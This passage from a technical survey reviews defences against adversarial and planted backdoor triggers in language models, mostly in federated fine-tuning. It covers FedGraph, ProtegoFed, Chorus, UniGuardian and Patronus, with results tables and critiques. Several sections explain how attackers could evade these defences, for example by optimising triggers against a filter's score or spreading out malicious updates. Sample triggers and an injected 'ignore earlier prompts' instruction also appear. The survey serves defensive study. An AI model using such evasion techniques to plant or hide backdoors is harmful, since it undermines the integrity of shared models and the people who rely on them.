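Universal adversarial training finds the one change that does the most damage on average:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{s \in S}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y, f_\theta(x \oplus s))\big]$$

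Suppose trigger A raises the loss to 4 on one review and leaves it at 0 on another, while trigger B does the reverse. Tailored attacks can use A on the first review and B on the second, for an average loss of 4. A universal attacker must use the same trigger on both, for an average loss of 2. Ordinary adversarial training therefore uses some of the model's capacity to defend against a threat that no universal trigger poses.

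Experiments on images are consistent with this. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) found that ordinary adversarial training worked surprisingly well against universal changes, but with an unnecessarily large loss of accuracy on clean images. It proposed dividing the training images into groups, which the survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) calls heaps, and computing one change for each. The method is the same as ordinary adversarial training if each heap contains one image, and becomes universal adversarial training if a single heap contains them all. It gave high robustness with a smaller loss of accuracy. *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) updated a single shared change at the same time as the weights, which took hardly any more computation than normal training.

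For text, a defender can train on small changes to embeddings, which take little computation but don't correspond to real words, or search for actual trigger words, which takes longer.

### Small embedding changes in a federation

Pang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *FedEAT*, used embedding changes to fine-tune large language models across clients. Each client turns an instruction into embeddings, takes several gradient steps to find a small change that raises the loss, and trains the model to give the right answer despite it. The server combines the clients' weights $w_k$ by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them:

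$$w = \arg\min_{w'} \sum_k \lVert w_k - w' \rVert$$

This reduces the influence of a single extreme update. The paper's formula for client training subtracts the loss on attacked inputs, which would train the model to get them wrong. The paper's algorithm lowers that loss instead, so the minus sign is probably a mistake.

Pang and colleagues trained four open models on general instructions, then tested them on classifying sentiment, detecting duplicate questions and two tasks about how a pair of texts relate. The attacked texts came from an existing benchmark. Some had words replaced, and one film review had the phrase "and false is not true" added at the end. Attack success is the share of correctly labelled examples that the model mislabels after the change. The table gives averages over the four tasks.

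| Model | Attack success, federated averaging | Attack success, FedEAT | Clean accuracy, federated averaging | Clean accuracy, FedEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-2B | 10.9% | 10.6% | 51.3% | 53.2% |
| Phi-3-mini | 25.9% | 25.2% | 77.2% | 75.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 15.0% | 16.6% | 62.5% | 70.1% |
| Zephyr-7B | 17.6% | 14.4% | 72.9% | 70.6% |

Pang and colleagues conclude that FedEAT makes models more robust, but only Zephyr improved by more than a percentage point. Most of Zephyr's gain came from the duplicate-question task, where attack success fell from 15% to 6%. Gemma's average means little, because on three of the tasks it answered "yes" whatever the input. Using the embedding attacks or the geometric median alone changed the averages by at most 2.4 points, and each made Mistral's average worse.

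Mistral's result may be better than it looks. On MNLI, one of the text-pair tasks, attack success rose from 19% to 30%, but clean accuracy also rose, from 52% to 74%. If both measures come from the same examples, the model labelled about 52% of them correctly under attack, up from 42%.

The experiment did not test universal triggers. Someone could add "and false is not true" to any review, but nobody had optimised the phrase against these models. The attacked texts also existed before training, whereas Kim and colleagues' insiders computed theirs on the finished model. Because all the clients were honest, the experiment provides no evidence about planted triggers.

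Uneven data also makes adversarial training harder. In *FedAPT*, Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained prompts for CLIP with each client holding ten classes of images that no other client had. A client could compute attacks only among its own classes, so it could not train the shared model to resist attacks that confuse them with other clients' classes. FedAPT therefore gives every client a running average of all clients' label embeddings, and uses it to generate prompts for the image encoder from the text prompts.

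After training on ImageNet, FedAPT labelled 28.4% of attacked images correctly, compared with 19.6% for the best of five alternatives. The advantage disappeared when clients had access to all the classes. The attacker tailored each change to its image and altered each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range, so these figures don't predict resistance to text triggers. The problem of clients missing some classes probably carries over to text. A client that holds only positive reviews can't search for a trigger that makes negative reviews look positive, so it can't train the model to resist one.

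### Retraining on triggers

Arockiaraj and colleagues took the slower option with a centrally trained film-review classifier. They repeated three steps:

1. Search the current model for triggers.
2. Put the triggers in front of training reviews and keep the correct labels.
3. Retrain the model for up to five passes over the data.

In the search for fluent triggers, the grammar filter starts from 100 candidate words per position and keeps combinations that follow patterns such as adverb, adjective and noun. The penalty for improbable phrases uses perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns the wording a lower probability. It subtracts 0.00005 times the trigger's perplexity from the classifier's loss, so a rise of 10,000 in perplexity cancels out a gain of 0.5 in the loss.

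On negative reviews, triggers such as "wondrously radiant vitality" cut accuracy from 89% to 12%. Proposing words at random instead of by the gradient, with the same filters, cut accuracy to 27% on negative reviews and 9% on positive ones, so sentiment words seem to account for much of the effect.

The next table gives the results of 100 rounds of retraining, which took about two hours.

| Training data after each search | Accuracy without a trigger | Accuracy on triggered negative reviews |
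|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 82.5% | 3.0% |
| Original reviews, with triggers added to 60% as extra examples | 78.7% | 32.9% |
| Original reviews, with triggers added to all as extra examples | 78.0% | 32.9% |
| Triggered reviews only | 83.9% | 48.8% |

The paper's abstract gives 12% as the starting point instead of 3%. Training only on triggered reviews worked best, possibly because the trigger then appears with both labels and doesn't help the model predict the right one. Arockiaraj and colleagues infer that the weakness came from the data, not the model. This fits the word associations in SNLI, but the experiment cannot separate the two causes, because retraining on new data also changes the model.

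The improvement is large, but the trigger still worked on more than half of the negative reviews. Progress was also slow, with accuracy under attack reaching only 11% to 23% in trial runs of 20 rounds. Since many of the triggers contain praise, a model that learns to ignore them may also learn to ignore genuine praise at the start of a review.

In a federation, honest clients would have to keep searching as the global model changed. It is an open question whether their searches would uncover a planted trigger, but another defence depends on searches doing something very similar.

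### Honeypots

Le and colleagues' defence, DARCY, plants its own triggers as bait. To protect a film-review classifier, the defender might pick the phrase "queen gambit", add it to negative reviews and train the model to label them positive. An attacker searching for a trigger that produces positive labels is likely to find this phrase or one that acts like it, because the planted phrase lowers the attacker's loss so much. The defender also trains a detector to recognise the pattern that the bait produces in the model's last layer. If the attacker's trigger produces the same pattern, the detector flags the text.

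Le and colleagues tested this defence on centrally trained classifiers, including BERT, with four datasets. In most cases it detected up to 99% of triggered texts and wrongly flagged less than 2% of clean ones, and the classifiers' performance on clean texts changed by no more than one percentage point.

Even these rates can produce many false alarms. If 100 of 100,000 messages contain a trigger, a filter with 99% detection and a 2% false-alarm rate catches 99 of them but also flags 1,998 clean messages, so only about one flag in 21 is correct.

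The main results are for an attacker who doesn't know about the bait. Le and colleagues also considered attackers who know about it, change their search to avoid it, or have the detector itself. They report that several baits per label keep the defence robust in a variety of these situations. None of the scenarios involves an attacker who also takes part in training.

Honeypots would be harder to use in a federation. Honest clients' training might gradually erase the bait, as it erases other backdoors. The bait is also a planted trigger, so it gives any client that discovers it a reliable way to attack anyone who runs the model without the detector. If a malicious client plants a separate trigger, its pattern in the last layer may be so different from the bait's that the detector misses it.

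### Removing odd words

Other filters look only at the text. ONION, a defence from 2021, tries to find words that don't belong. As *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) explains, it removes each word in turn and calculates

$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

where $p_0$ is the perplexity of the whole text and $p_i$ is its perplexity without word $i$. If removing "cf" lowers the perplexity from 300 to 80, the word's score is 220. The filter deletes words that score above a threshold.

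Longer triggers can get round this. If "zoning" is removed, a review still begins with "tapping fiennes" and reads oddly, so the score for "zoning" may be low. Removing one word from a fluent phrase can even make the text less natural. *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023) tested ONION on planted triggers that preserved sentence structure, and ONION missed many more than it caught.

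An attacker who knows about a perplexity filter can also include it in the search. The penalty that Arockiaraj and colleagues put on improbable phrases does this, though they didn't test their triggers against a filter. More generally, an attacker with a copy of a filter could add its score to the loss:

$$\min_s\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big[\ell\big(y^*, f(s, x_j)\big) + \lambda\, q(s, x_j)\Big]$$

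Here $q$ is the filter's suspicion score and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. A federated client that receives both the model and the filter can run this search.

### Comparing altered copies

Some filters alter the text and check how the model's output changes. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) describes RAP as adding a word that sharply lowers the model's confidence on clean text. A planted trigger keeps the model on the attacker's answer, so the extra word barely changes its confidence on triggered text. SmoothLLM makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt and checks whether the answers are consistent.

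Lin, Lao and colleagues (2025), in *UniGuardian*, mask words instead. The model first answers the original prompt. The filter then makes masked copies and measures how much each one changes the model's support for that same answer. For copy $i$, the score is

$$S_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big(\sigma(L_{i,j}) - \sigma(L_{b,j})\big)^2$$

where $k$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $L_{i,j}$ and $L_{b,j}$ are the model's raw scores for token $j$ with the masked and original prompts, and $\sigma$ squeezes those scores into the range from 0 to 1. If one copy changes much more than the rest, its mask has probably hidden a trigger. The suspicion score is the largest $S_i$, expressed as a number of standard deviations above the average.

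Suppose nine copies score 0.1 and a tenth scores 1.0. The average is 0.19 and the standard deviation is 0.27, so the suspicion score is 3. If five copies score 0.1 and five score 1.0, the suspicion score is only 1. The method therefore works best when few of the masks disrupt the attack. For a 118-word prompt, it makes 236 copies and hides about four words in each, which gives a 99.97% chance of hiding any given trigger word at least once.

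Lin and colleagues compared these filters on centrally trained models with 3 to 70 billion weights. The table gives the chance that a filter ranks a randomly chosen triggered text as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ranges cover different datasets and models.

| Trigger | ONION | RAP | SmoothLLM | UniGuardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted "cf" | 0.58–0.71 | 0.52–0.92 | 0.58–0.65 | 0.94–1.00 |
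| Planted "I watched 3D movies" | 0.29–0.41 | 0.50–0.82 | 0.65–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Tags such as "#Disappointed" | 0.53–0.63 | no result | about 0.50 | 0.75–0.81 |
| An instruction to ignore earlier prompts and apologise | 0.21–0.28 | 0.48–0.55 | 0.55–0.86 | 0.78–0.90 |

ONION ranked texts with the fluent planted phrase as less suspicious than clean ones more than half the time. SmoothLLM detects attacks by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". The planted triggers made the model produce apologies, which may have helped SmoothLLM detect them. SmoothLLM did no better than chance against the tags, which changed the model's label without producing an apology.

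UniGuardian was the most reliable of the four, especially against planted triggers. It also scored at least 0.98 when the attacker scattered two planted words through the prompt. The tags are closer to found triggers, since the models had learned to respond to them through ordinary training. But the researchers chose the tags by hand and counted only texts on which the tags worked. The study has no results for triggers from a gradient search.

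UniGuardian performed worse against harmful requests that another model had reworded to be subtler. It scored 0.67, compared with 0.81 for asking a language model whether to allow the request. Lin and colleagues call this an adaptive attack, but it reworded each request separately and didn't optimise the wording against UniGuardian's score. An attacker who optimised against that score might evade detection more easily, for example by using a trigger that still works when some of its words are missing.

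The scores in the table also don't give a false-alarm rate, which depends on the threshold. The threshold with the highest accuracy was about 4 for one set of prompts and 6 to 7 for another. Lin and colleagues suggest using harmless prompts from the system's own users to choose the threshold, then checking the result on fresh data. Computation is another obstacle, because checking and answering one prompt on the 70-billion-weight model took 15 seconds on average in one test, even with all the copies running in parallel.

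### Blocking a repeated trigger

Unlike an attacker who tailors each input, a universal attacker reuses the same words, so a defender who identifies them once can block them everywhere. Even ten unrelated reviews that start with "zoning tapping fiennes" would stand out in a company's records. In a federation, however, the texts may stay on the clients' devices, where nobody can notice the repetition unless clients share counts of suspicious phrases.

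The defender can also look for triggers before anyone uses them. *WeDef* (2022) describes a test for planted words that inserts one word at a time into 100 clean texts and flags any word that changes more than 90% of the model's answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, this takes five million runs, which is feasible for a small classifier, but testing every pair of words would take 250 billion. For longer triggers, the defender needs a gradient search like the attacker's, which may miss the trigger the attacker uses.

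The 90% threshold would also miss many found triggers. The best single word that Wallace and colleagues found for positive film reviews reduced accuracy to 46%, so it changed only about half of the answers. The test would catch "nobody" in SNLI, but blocking such a common word would mean rejecting many ordinary sentences.

Le and colleagues tried a broader version, in which the defender attacks the model several times and trains a detector on the resulting triggers. It worked about as well as DARCY on three datasets, but on the fourth, a set of film reviews, it averaged only about 0.75 on the scale used in the last table. They suggest that this dataset has too many natural weaknesses for a few attacks to cover.

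Blocking is likely to last longer against planted triggers than against found ones. An attacker who has left the training cannot change the words to which the model responds, but someone with a copy of the weights can search for another trigger. The model may also respond to close variants of a planted trigger, so the defender would need to test those before relying on a blocklist.

In the table below, "tested" means that researchers measured the defence against that kind of trigger, always on centrally trained models. "Inferred" means that the answer follows from reasoning or related experiments.

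| Defence | Found triggers | Planted triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee for replaced words or small embedding changes | Inferred: covers only triggers within the limit | Inferred: same |
| Guarantee for every insertion up to a given length | Inferred: covers triggers up to that length | Inferred: same |
| Heavy random masking with optimised instructions | Tested: lowers success by about 35% | Inferred: helps if most copies hide the whole trigger |
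| Tailored adversarial training in a federation (FedEAT, FedAPT) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Retraining on triggers from a search | Tested: accuracy under attack rises from 3% to 49% | Unknown |
| Removal of odd words (ONION) | Inferred: weak against fluent triggers | Tested: ranges from worse than chance to moderate |
| Honeypots (DARCY) | Tested: up to 99% detection with under 2% false alarms in most cases | Unknown |
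| Masked copies (UniGuardian) | Tested on hand-picked tags: moderate; unknown for triggers from a gradient search | Tested: strong |
| Searching for triggers and blocking them | Tested with a detector trained on the defender's own searches: strong on three of four datasets; inferred: an attacker can search again | Inferred: lasting if the defender finds the trigger and its variants |

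## What can the server and honest participants detect or repair?

Only tests on the model itself can detect both found and planted triggers. Inspecting clients' updates cannot reveal a found trigger, because an attacker who only searches for one can send honest updates in every round. Inspecting the training data doesn't help either, because a found trigger exploits what a model learns from honest examples. Defenders can also check the updates as they arrive, or the data before training begins, for signs of planted triggers.

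### When honest clients disagree

Methods for detecting bad updates usually rely on honest updates being similar, so they work poorly when clients hold different data. Suppose three hospitals treat different diseases, and their updates point in unrelated directions. Two attackers plant the same trigger, so their updates point in almost the same direction. If the server keeps only the largest group of similar updates, it will keep the attackers' updates and discard the hospitals'. Rejecting similar updates instead can discard honest ones, because two hospitals with the same kind of patients may also send similar updates.

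Chen and colleagues designed FedGraph to use the similarity between attackers without comparing honest updates directly. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It computes the cosine similarity between every pair of updates, which measures whether they point in the same direction, whatever their length.
2. It links two clients if their similarity is above 0.8.
3. It describes each client by three numbers: how many links it has, how often it lies on the shortest path between two other clients, and how close it is to everyone else in the network of links.
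4. It runs HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups nearby points and labels the rest as outliers, on these descriptions. A group must contain more than half of the clients.
5. It gives outliers a weight of zero and averages the other updates, with more weight for clients that fit the group well.

The third step matters most. In one example with ten clients, the four attackers were all linked to each other, and the six honest clients had no links. The honest updates had little in common, but all six clients had the same description (0, 0, 0), so they formed the majority group. In another example, the honest clients were all linked to each other, and their descriptions again matched.

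Chen and colleagues found that leaving out the one of the three numbers that concerns shortest paths harmed detection most. They attribute this to attackers' tendency to form bridges between groups of honest clients. But this number is zero for every client in both of their published examples, so the explanation is doubtful.

### How well FedGraph worked

In the experiments, ten clients, up to four of them malicious, trained LoRA adapters for Llama-2-7B-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The attackers poisoned half of their data and multiplied their updates by 1.2. They used five kinds of trigger, including the made-up word "BadMagic", the phrase "Current year: 2024" and a set of three words that had to appear together. The table gives the range across models and triggers.

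| Attacker's goal | Plain averaging, with trigger | FedGraph, with trigger | FedGraph, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with harmful requests | 28–57% | 0–21% | 0–14% |
| Give a negative answer | 7–92% | 0–4% | 0–2% |
| Refuse to answer | 21–91% | 0–18% | 0–3% |
| Mislabel film reviews | 51–76% | 29–50% | 30–50% |

According to the paper's abstract, FedGraph consistently reduces attack success to below 10%, but some of the reported rates are higher. The highest are for film reviews, where the model with FedGraph gave the attacker's label about equally often with and without the trigger, so little of the backdoor remained. The rates of 21% for harmful requests and 18% for refusals are more serious, because the model rarely behaved in either way without the trigger.

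When the attackers wanted negative answers from Llama-2, FedGraph excluded 95.5% of malicious updates and 2.3% of honest ones. Two older defences excluded honest updates at a higher rate than malicious ones. FLAME excluded 16% of malicious updates and 50% of honest ones, and FreqFed excluded 23% and 52%. FreqFed had done much better in the experiments on scattered poison described earlier, where all clients' data came from the same distribution.

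Chen and colleagues made the clients' data differ only in text length. The most uneven division still reduced detection of the "Current year: 2024" attack to 56%, and FedGraph wrongly excluded 15% of honest updates. Data from hospitals with different specialities, or from companies that write in different languages, might differ much more.

FedGraph also depends on having several attackers to compare. With only one malicious client, it excluded that client's updates just 30% to 40% of the time. Attack success stayed at 1% or less, but most of these attacks also failed under plain averaging. FedGraph did worse against three attackers who used "Current year: 2024". It caught only 17% of their updates, and the attack succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 31% without any defence.

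Chen and colleagues' results don't establish whether FedGraph preserves the model's ordinary performance. The reported perplexity was 353 with FedGraph and 255,749 with plain averaging. Guessing uniformly among Llama-2's 32,000 tokens would give a perplexity of 32,000, so either the training or the measurement must have gone badly wrong for the averaged model. Scores for overlap with reference answers were also close to zero for every method.

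The extra computation is modest. With 50 clients, combining the updates took 0.75 seconds instead of 0.11, making each round about 20% longer. Chen and colleagues expect a similar percentage in real use, but their clients trained for only two steps per round. If local training took 30 seconds instead of three, the same delay would add only about 2%. The number of client pairs matters more in large federations, since it grows from 1,225 with 50 clients to 499,500 with 1,000.

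### Attackers who avoid looking alike

An attacker who knows about FedGraph could try to make the malicious updates less similar. Chen and colleagues argue that this would weaken the attack, because using fewer malicious clients or less poison reduced its success. They also found that doubling the size of malicious updates made the model produce nonsense. But they did not test an attacker who keeps the same number of malicious clients and the same amount of poison while adding different changes to each update.

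A simple calculation suggests why that test matters. Suppose every attacker sends the same push of length 1 towards the backdoor, plus a private change of length $\rho$ at right angles to the push and to the other attackers' changes. The cosine similarity between two attackers is then

$$\frac{1}{1+\rho^2}$$

With $\rho = 0.6$ the similarity is 0.74, which is too low for a link. When the server averages ten updates, four of them malicious, the shared push keeps a length of 0.4, while the private changes partly cancel, leaving a length of only 0.12. The attack therefore loses little strength. The attackers now have the same description as honest clients if those clients also have no links. If honest clients are closely linked, the attackers would stand out and would have to imitate that pattern instead.

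### Poisoned examples on honest clients

Comparing clients does not help much when all of them hold some of the same poison. In *ProtegoFed*, Zhao and colleagues instead look for the poisoned examples and remove them once, before training starts. The method assumes that clients are honest and want to clean their data.

Each client computes a separate gradient for every training example. Poisoned examples push the model towards the same output, so their gradients tend to be similar. The client then applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites each gradient as a sum of low- and high-frequency waves. Earlier work suggests that backdoors show up mostly in the low frequencies. The client then reduces the result to two dimensions and groups its examples into clusters.

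The largest cluster is usually the clean one, but a client with a lot of poison could pick the wrong cluster. The server therefore helps:

1. Each client sends the average of its largest cluster, using the full transformed gradients.
2. The server clusters these averages and computes the centre of the largest group.
3. Each client adds that centre to its own examples, clusters them again, and keeps only the cluster that contains the centre.

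Clients need the gradient of just one matrix, a LoRA matrix $B$ in the model's last layer, which has 16,384 numbers. Using the matching matrix $A$ instead reduced detection from 100% to 37% in one test. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the random starting values of $A$ disturb the clustering. The mathematics offers a simpler explanation. If $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, then

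$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial B} = \delta\,(Ax)^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A} = B^{\top}\delta\, x^{\top}$$

Before training, $B$ is zero, so the gradient for $A$ is zero for every example and contains no information about which examples are poisoned.

In the main experiments, 25 clients fine-tuned Vicuna-7B on four question-answering datasets, with poison in 10% of each client's data. The triggers included rare tokens, a full sentence and a biblical writing style. ProtegoFed found 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples, and attack success fell to zero in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger. GraCeFul, an earlier filter that each client ran alone, found 68% to 100%. On most of the datasets, a client had only about 200 examples, which may be too few to reliably separate clusters of poisoned and clean examples on its own.

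Missing a few poisoned examples evidently did no harm. At 92% detection, the remaining poison makes up about 0.8% of the data, and in the earlier experiments with Llama-2 and Vicuna, 1% poison in a single client had almost no effect.

ProtegoFed's false alarms varied by model. On one dataset, it removed hardly any clean examples for models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. For Llama-3.2-1B, the reported scores imply that nearly half of the examples it removed were clean, and for Gemma-2-9B more than a third. When no data was poisoned, the filter reduced accuracy on the four datasets by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points. The whole procedure took about 13 seconds, or around 1% of the training time, and training then ran slightly faster because the datasets were smaller.

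### When poison is in the majority

The server's help matters most when some clients have more poisoned examples than clean ones. Zhao and colleagues tested a federation in which 40% of clients had 10% of their examples poisoned and the rest had 70% poisoned. Clients working alone found only 11% of the poisoned examples, because most of them mistook the poison for clean data, but they found 99% when they used the server's centre.

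This result depends on the attackers using different triggers. The heavily poisoned clients were split into two equal groups, each with its own trigger and target output, so the 40% of clients with mostly clean data were still the largest group. If both poisoned groups had used the same trigger, the server would probably have chosen the poisoned centre, and every client would have kept the wrong examples. ProtegoFed also fails when most of the data on every client is poisoned.

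In the test against an adaptive attacker, the attacker linked one trigger to four different outputs to make the poisoned gradients less alike. Detection fell to 62%, but the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time even without a defence, so the test is less informative than it seems. An attacker could also use several triggers, each with its own output and a small share of the poison, and some of those backdoors might work.

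Malicious clients can ignore the filter. When 40% of clients did so and sent false averages to the server, honest clients still found more than 99% of their own poisoned examples, but the backdoor in the final model succeeded 40% of the time. Adding FreqFed on the server reduced the backdoor's success rate to zero. FreqFed alone had left it at about 98%, so cleaning the honest clients' data apparently made the malicious updates easier to recognise.

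### Without a central server

FedGraph and ProtegoFed both need a server that receives information from every client. In fully decentralised learning, each participant sees only the models of a few neighbours. An honest participant that averages in a poisoned adapter can pass the backdoor on to others that have had no direct contact with the attacker.

In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) measured how a backdoor spreads among 16 participants, each connected to three others. A single attacker planted "BadMagic" as a trigger for refusals. The attacker's neighbours seemed unaffected for about ten rounds, but then attack success rose quickly, reaching an average of 48% to 63% by the end of training. A defender who tested only the early versions would have missed the backdoor.

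Their defence, Chorus, judges an adapter by how it behaves. Each receiver loads the adapter onto the shared base model and runs two tests.

In one test, the receiver of an adapter shows the model some example questions and answers. One of the questions contains an arbitrary word, such as "Placid", and its answer is a refusal. The receiver then asks a new question containing the same word. A model with a refusal backdoor is much more likely to copy the refusal than a clean model, even though "Placid" is not the attacker's trigger. The receiver flags the adapter if the model refuses more than 25% of such questions, and everyone who received the same adapter votes on whether to reject it.

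The other test looks for a memorised refusal. The receiver first collects phrases that the adapter keeps producing, then measures how much more likely a phrase $y$ becomes after the model has seen it in an example:

$$\Delta(\theta, y) = \ell_\theta(y \mid \text{with example}) - \ell_\theta(y \mid \text{without example})$$

Here $\ell_\theta$ is the average log-probability per token under adapter $\theta$. Showing a model the phrase raises the phrase's log-probability a lot if the model has not memorised it, but changes it little if the phrase was already likely. In one case, the change was 1.07 for the receiver's own adapter and −0.08 for the attacker's, a ratio of −0.07. Chorus rejects an adapter if this ratio is below 0.1 for any phrase tested.

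The next table gives averages over three runs with different random seeds. AlignIns, which Biswas and colleagues adapted for comparison, looks for updates that point in a different direction from the others.

| Model and data | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Chorus | Honest adapters rejected, Chorus | Honest adapters rejected, AlignIns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 48.2% | 1.9% | 0.1% | 37.3% |
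| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | 53.0% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 62.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | 60.0% | 0.0% | 4.7% | 35.7% |

Chorus rejected every malicious adapter in every round, and the model's loss on ordinary text stayed almost the same as with a perfect defence given the attacker's identity. AlignIns rejected so many honest adapters because it scores each one by how far it lies from the others, and some adapter is always furthest from the middle, even when no one is attacking. When Biswas and colleagues computed one of its two scores over all 16 participants, which gave it more adapters to compare, AlignIns still rejected 48% of honest adapters in the first round.

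Used alone, each of the two tests missed 8% to 10% of malicious adapters. The first became weaker over time because the attacker's adapter copied other examples less as it memorised its own trigger. The adapter's average refusal rate on the test questions fell from 93% in round 3 to 47% in round 24. The second test needed several rounds to collect phrases.

### What Chorus might miss

Biswas and colleagues studied only refusals, and both tests rely on the backdoor causing them. A backdoor that inserts a differently worded advertisement into each answer might leave no fixed phrase to find. The tests also assume that most participants who receive an adapter are honest.

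In the runs used to check the second test, a threshold of 0.1 separated malicious adapters from honest ones perfectly. Malicious adapters never scored above 0.024, and honest ones never scored below 0.110. The margin on the honest side is small, so a slightly more unusual honest adapter would score below the threshold and be classified as malicious.

Biswas and colleagues also tested, in a single run, an attacker who knew the first test and trained the adapter to answer normally when the test words appeared. By round 15, the attacker passed the first test with all three neighbours, and only the second test still detected it. The attacker did not train against the second test, for example by varying the wording of the refusal, so the experiment gives little evidence about an attacker who knows the whole defence.

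Chorus takes a lot of computation, because every receiver must generate text with every adapter it receives. Training took 3.0 to 4.1 times as long as without a defence. The messages between receivers added only 404 bytes to each adapter of about 80 MB.

### Recovering a trigger from the model

A defender who has the finished model can search it, much as an attacker would, for short sequences that have an unusually strong effect on its output. The defender can then test these candidates on new texts and either block them at the input or retrain the model to ignore them.

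*Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) searches for trigger words in language models that somebody else trained and published. In the attacks it covers, the trigger makes the model turn any text into nearly the same internal vector. A classifier built on that model then gives the same label to every triggered text, whatever task it has learned. Patronus searches for the words because they stay the same during fine-tuning, which changes the weights and may move the vector.

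It searches for several triggers at once, using the first-order scoring formula that Wallace and colleagues used for found triggers. The loss rewards a set of candidates with three properties:

- Adding a trigger moves a text's vector far from where it was.
- Different texts with the same trigger end up close together.
- Texts with different triggers end up apart.

The first two effects were strong in BERT. In a clean model, the vectors of a text with and without the trigger had a cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.08 in a backdoored model. The similarity between different triggered texts was 0.65 in the clean model and 0.99 in the backdoored one.

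Zhao and colleagues tested Patronus on eight families of models, including BERT, RoBERTa and BART. Patronus found at least one trigger in 435 of 436 backdoored models, and one trigger is enough to reject a model. After five rounds of searching, it found 99% to 100% of single-token triggers, but only 77% to 86% of longer words that the model splits into several tokens. These searches took 12 to 32 hours for a batch of about 30 models.

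Repair worked even when the list of recovered triggers was incomplete. The defender adds the recovered triggers to training texts, keeps the correct labels and fine-tunes the model on the texts with and without triggers. The table shows the share of triggered texts that the model gave the attacker's label on four tasks, for one of the attacks on BERT.

| Task | Clean model | Backdoored model | After retraining |
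|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8.0% | 100% | 7.7% |
| Offensive language | 30.9% | 100% | 29.9% |
| Spam | 0.4% | 58.6% | 0.7% |
| News topics | 5.6% | 78.0% | 3.6% |

Accuracy on ordinary text fell by at most 0.7 percentage points on any of the nine tasks tested. Zhao and colleagues explain that several triggers share the same region of the model's internal space, so correcting most of them also disables those the search missed. An attacker who gave each trigger a separate mechanism could make this repair less effective.

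For a federation, Patronus would be most useful before the first round, to check the public model that every participant is about to download. It might also work on the global model between rounds, but the search would need a different loss, because a malicious client usually targets one output on one task and doesn't need to give all triggered texts similar internal representations.

### Is a recovered trigger planted or found?

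Patronus can probably distinguish the backdoors it was designed for from ordinary weaknesses, because honest training seldom makes a model represent unrelated texts almost identically. How strongly a trigger affects the output is a much poorer guide to whether it was planted, since "nobody", a trigger that was found rather than planted, worked more often than many planted triggers do.

Some triggers fit neither description well. When Zhao and colleagues planted triggers in RoBERTa and DeBERTa, words they had not chosen sometimes became triggers too. The attack creates these triggers, but the attacker may not know about them.

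The server can keep every version of the global model, which gives it evidence that the buyer of a finished model lacks. Suppose a recovered trigger succeeds on 4% of texts in the original model, 5% after round 20, 61% after round 30 and 90% after round 40. The sudden rise suggests that something happened between rounds 20 and 30. If the trigger instead succeeds on 85% of texts in the original model, the federation's clients did not plant it, although someone might have done so earlier. A sudden rise does not prove that a client planted the trigger, because honest training can also create new weaknesses. For example, the model may learn a link between a word and a label from one client's data.

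Saved versions also offer a simple repair. If the clients trained only an adapter, the server can return to the adapter from round 20, discarding everything learned since. This removes a trigger planted after round 20, but not one that was in the base model from the start.

Found triggers are harder to remove by retraining than planted ones. When Arockiaraj and colleagues retrained a film-review classifier on found triggers, newly found ones still worked on more than half of the negative reviews. Patronus reduced the success rate of planted triggers to the level seen in a clean model. The models and attacks differ, but the contrast makes sense because a planted trigger is an extra association that the model can lose without harm, whereas found triggers often use associations that also help it with ordinary text.

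### Reading the weights directly

Checking an adapter's weights for signs of poisoning would be quicker than testing the text it generates. Merenciano and colleagues proposed a classifier that learns from adapters already known to be clean or poisoned, using features such as how strongly an adapter's changes concentrate in a few directions. Biswas and colleagues tested it on their own adapters, giving it the correct labels to learn from. It detected an attacker who ignored its neighbours' adapters, but it caught none of the 22 adapters from an attacker who averaged in its neighbours' adapters like the other participants, even though the trigger worked every time.

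The classifier had learned to recognise adapters trained in isolation. Its failure matters for ordinary federated learning because every client there starts each round from the shared adapter, so a malicious client looks more like the attacker the classifier missed.

Biswas and colleagues also tried a method by Bullwinkel and colleagues that reconstructs a trigger from fragments that leak into a backdoored model's output. To make leaks as likely as possible, they trained an adapter with a long trigger and 30% poisoned data. The trigger never appeared in 586,120 characters of generated text. The method may work for other models and other ways of planting a backdoor, but defenders can't rely on the trigger leaking.

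### Hidden updates

FedGraph needs the individual client updates, but secure aggregation hides them from the server. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. The random numbers cancel when the server sums the updates.

| Client | Real update | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 + 20 − 7 = 16 |
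| 2 | 5 | 5 − 20 + 4 = −11 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 + 7 − 4 = 2 |
| Sum | 7 | 7 |

Under secure aggregation, the server gets the correct sum, but each client's numbers are meaningless without the secrets used to hide them, so the server can't compute a cosine similarity, a median or the distances for Multi-Krum. ProtegoFed is partly compatible with secure aggregation, because clients could hide their model updates and reveal only the averages of their example gradients. The server still has to see each average separately to leave out the poisoned ones, so the averages themselves can't be securely aggregated. SABRE-FL, the defence for image prompts described earlier, also has to examine what each client sends.

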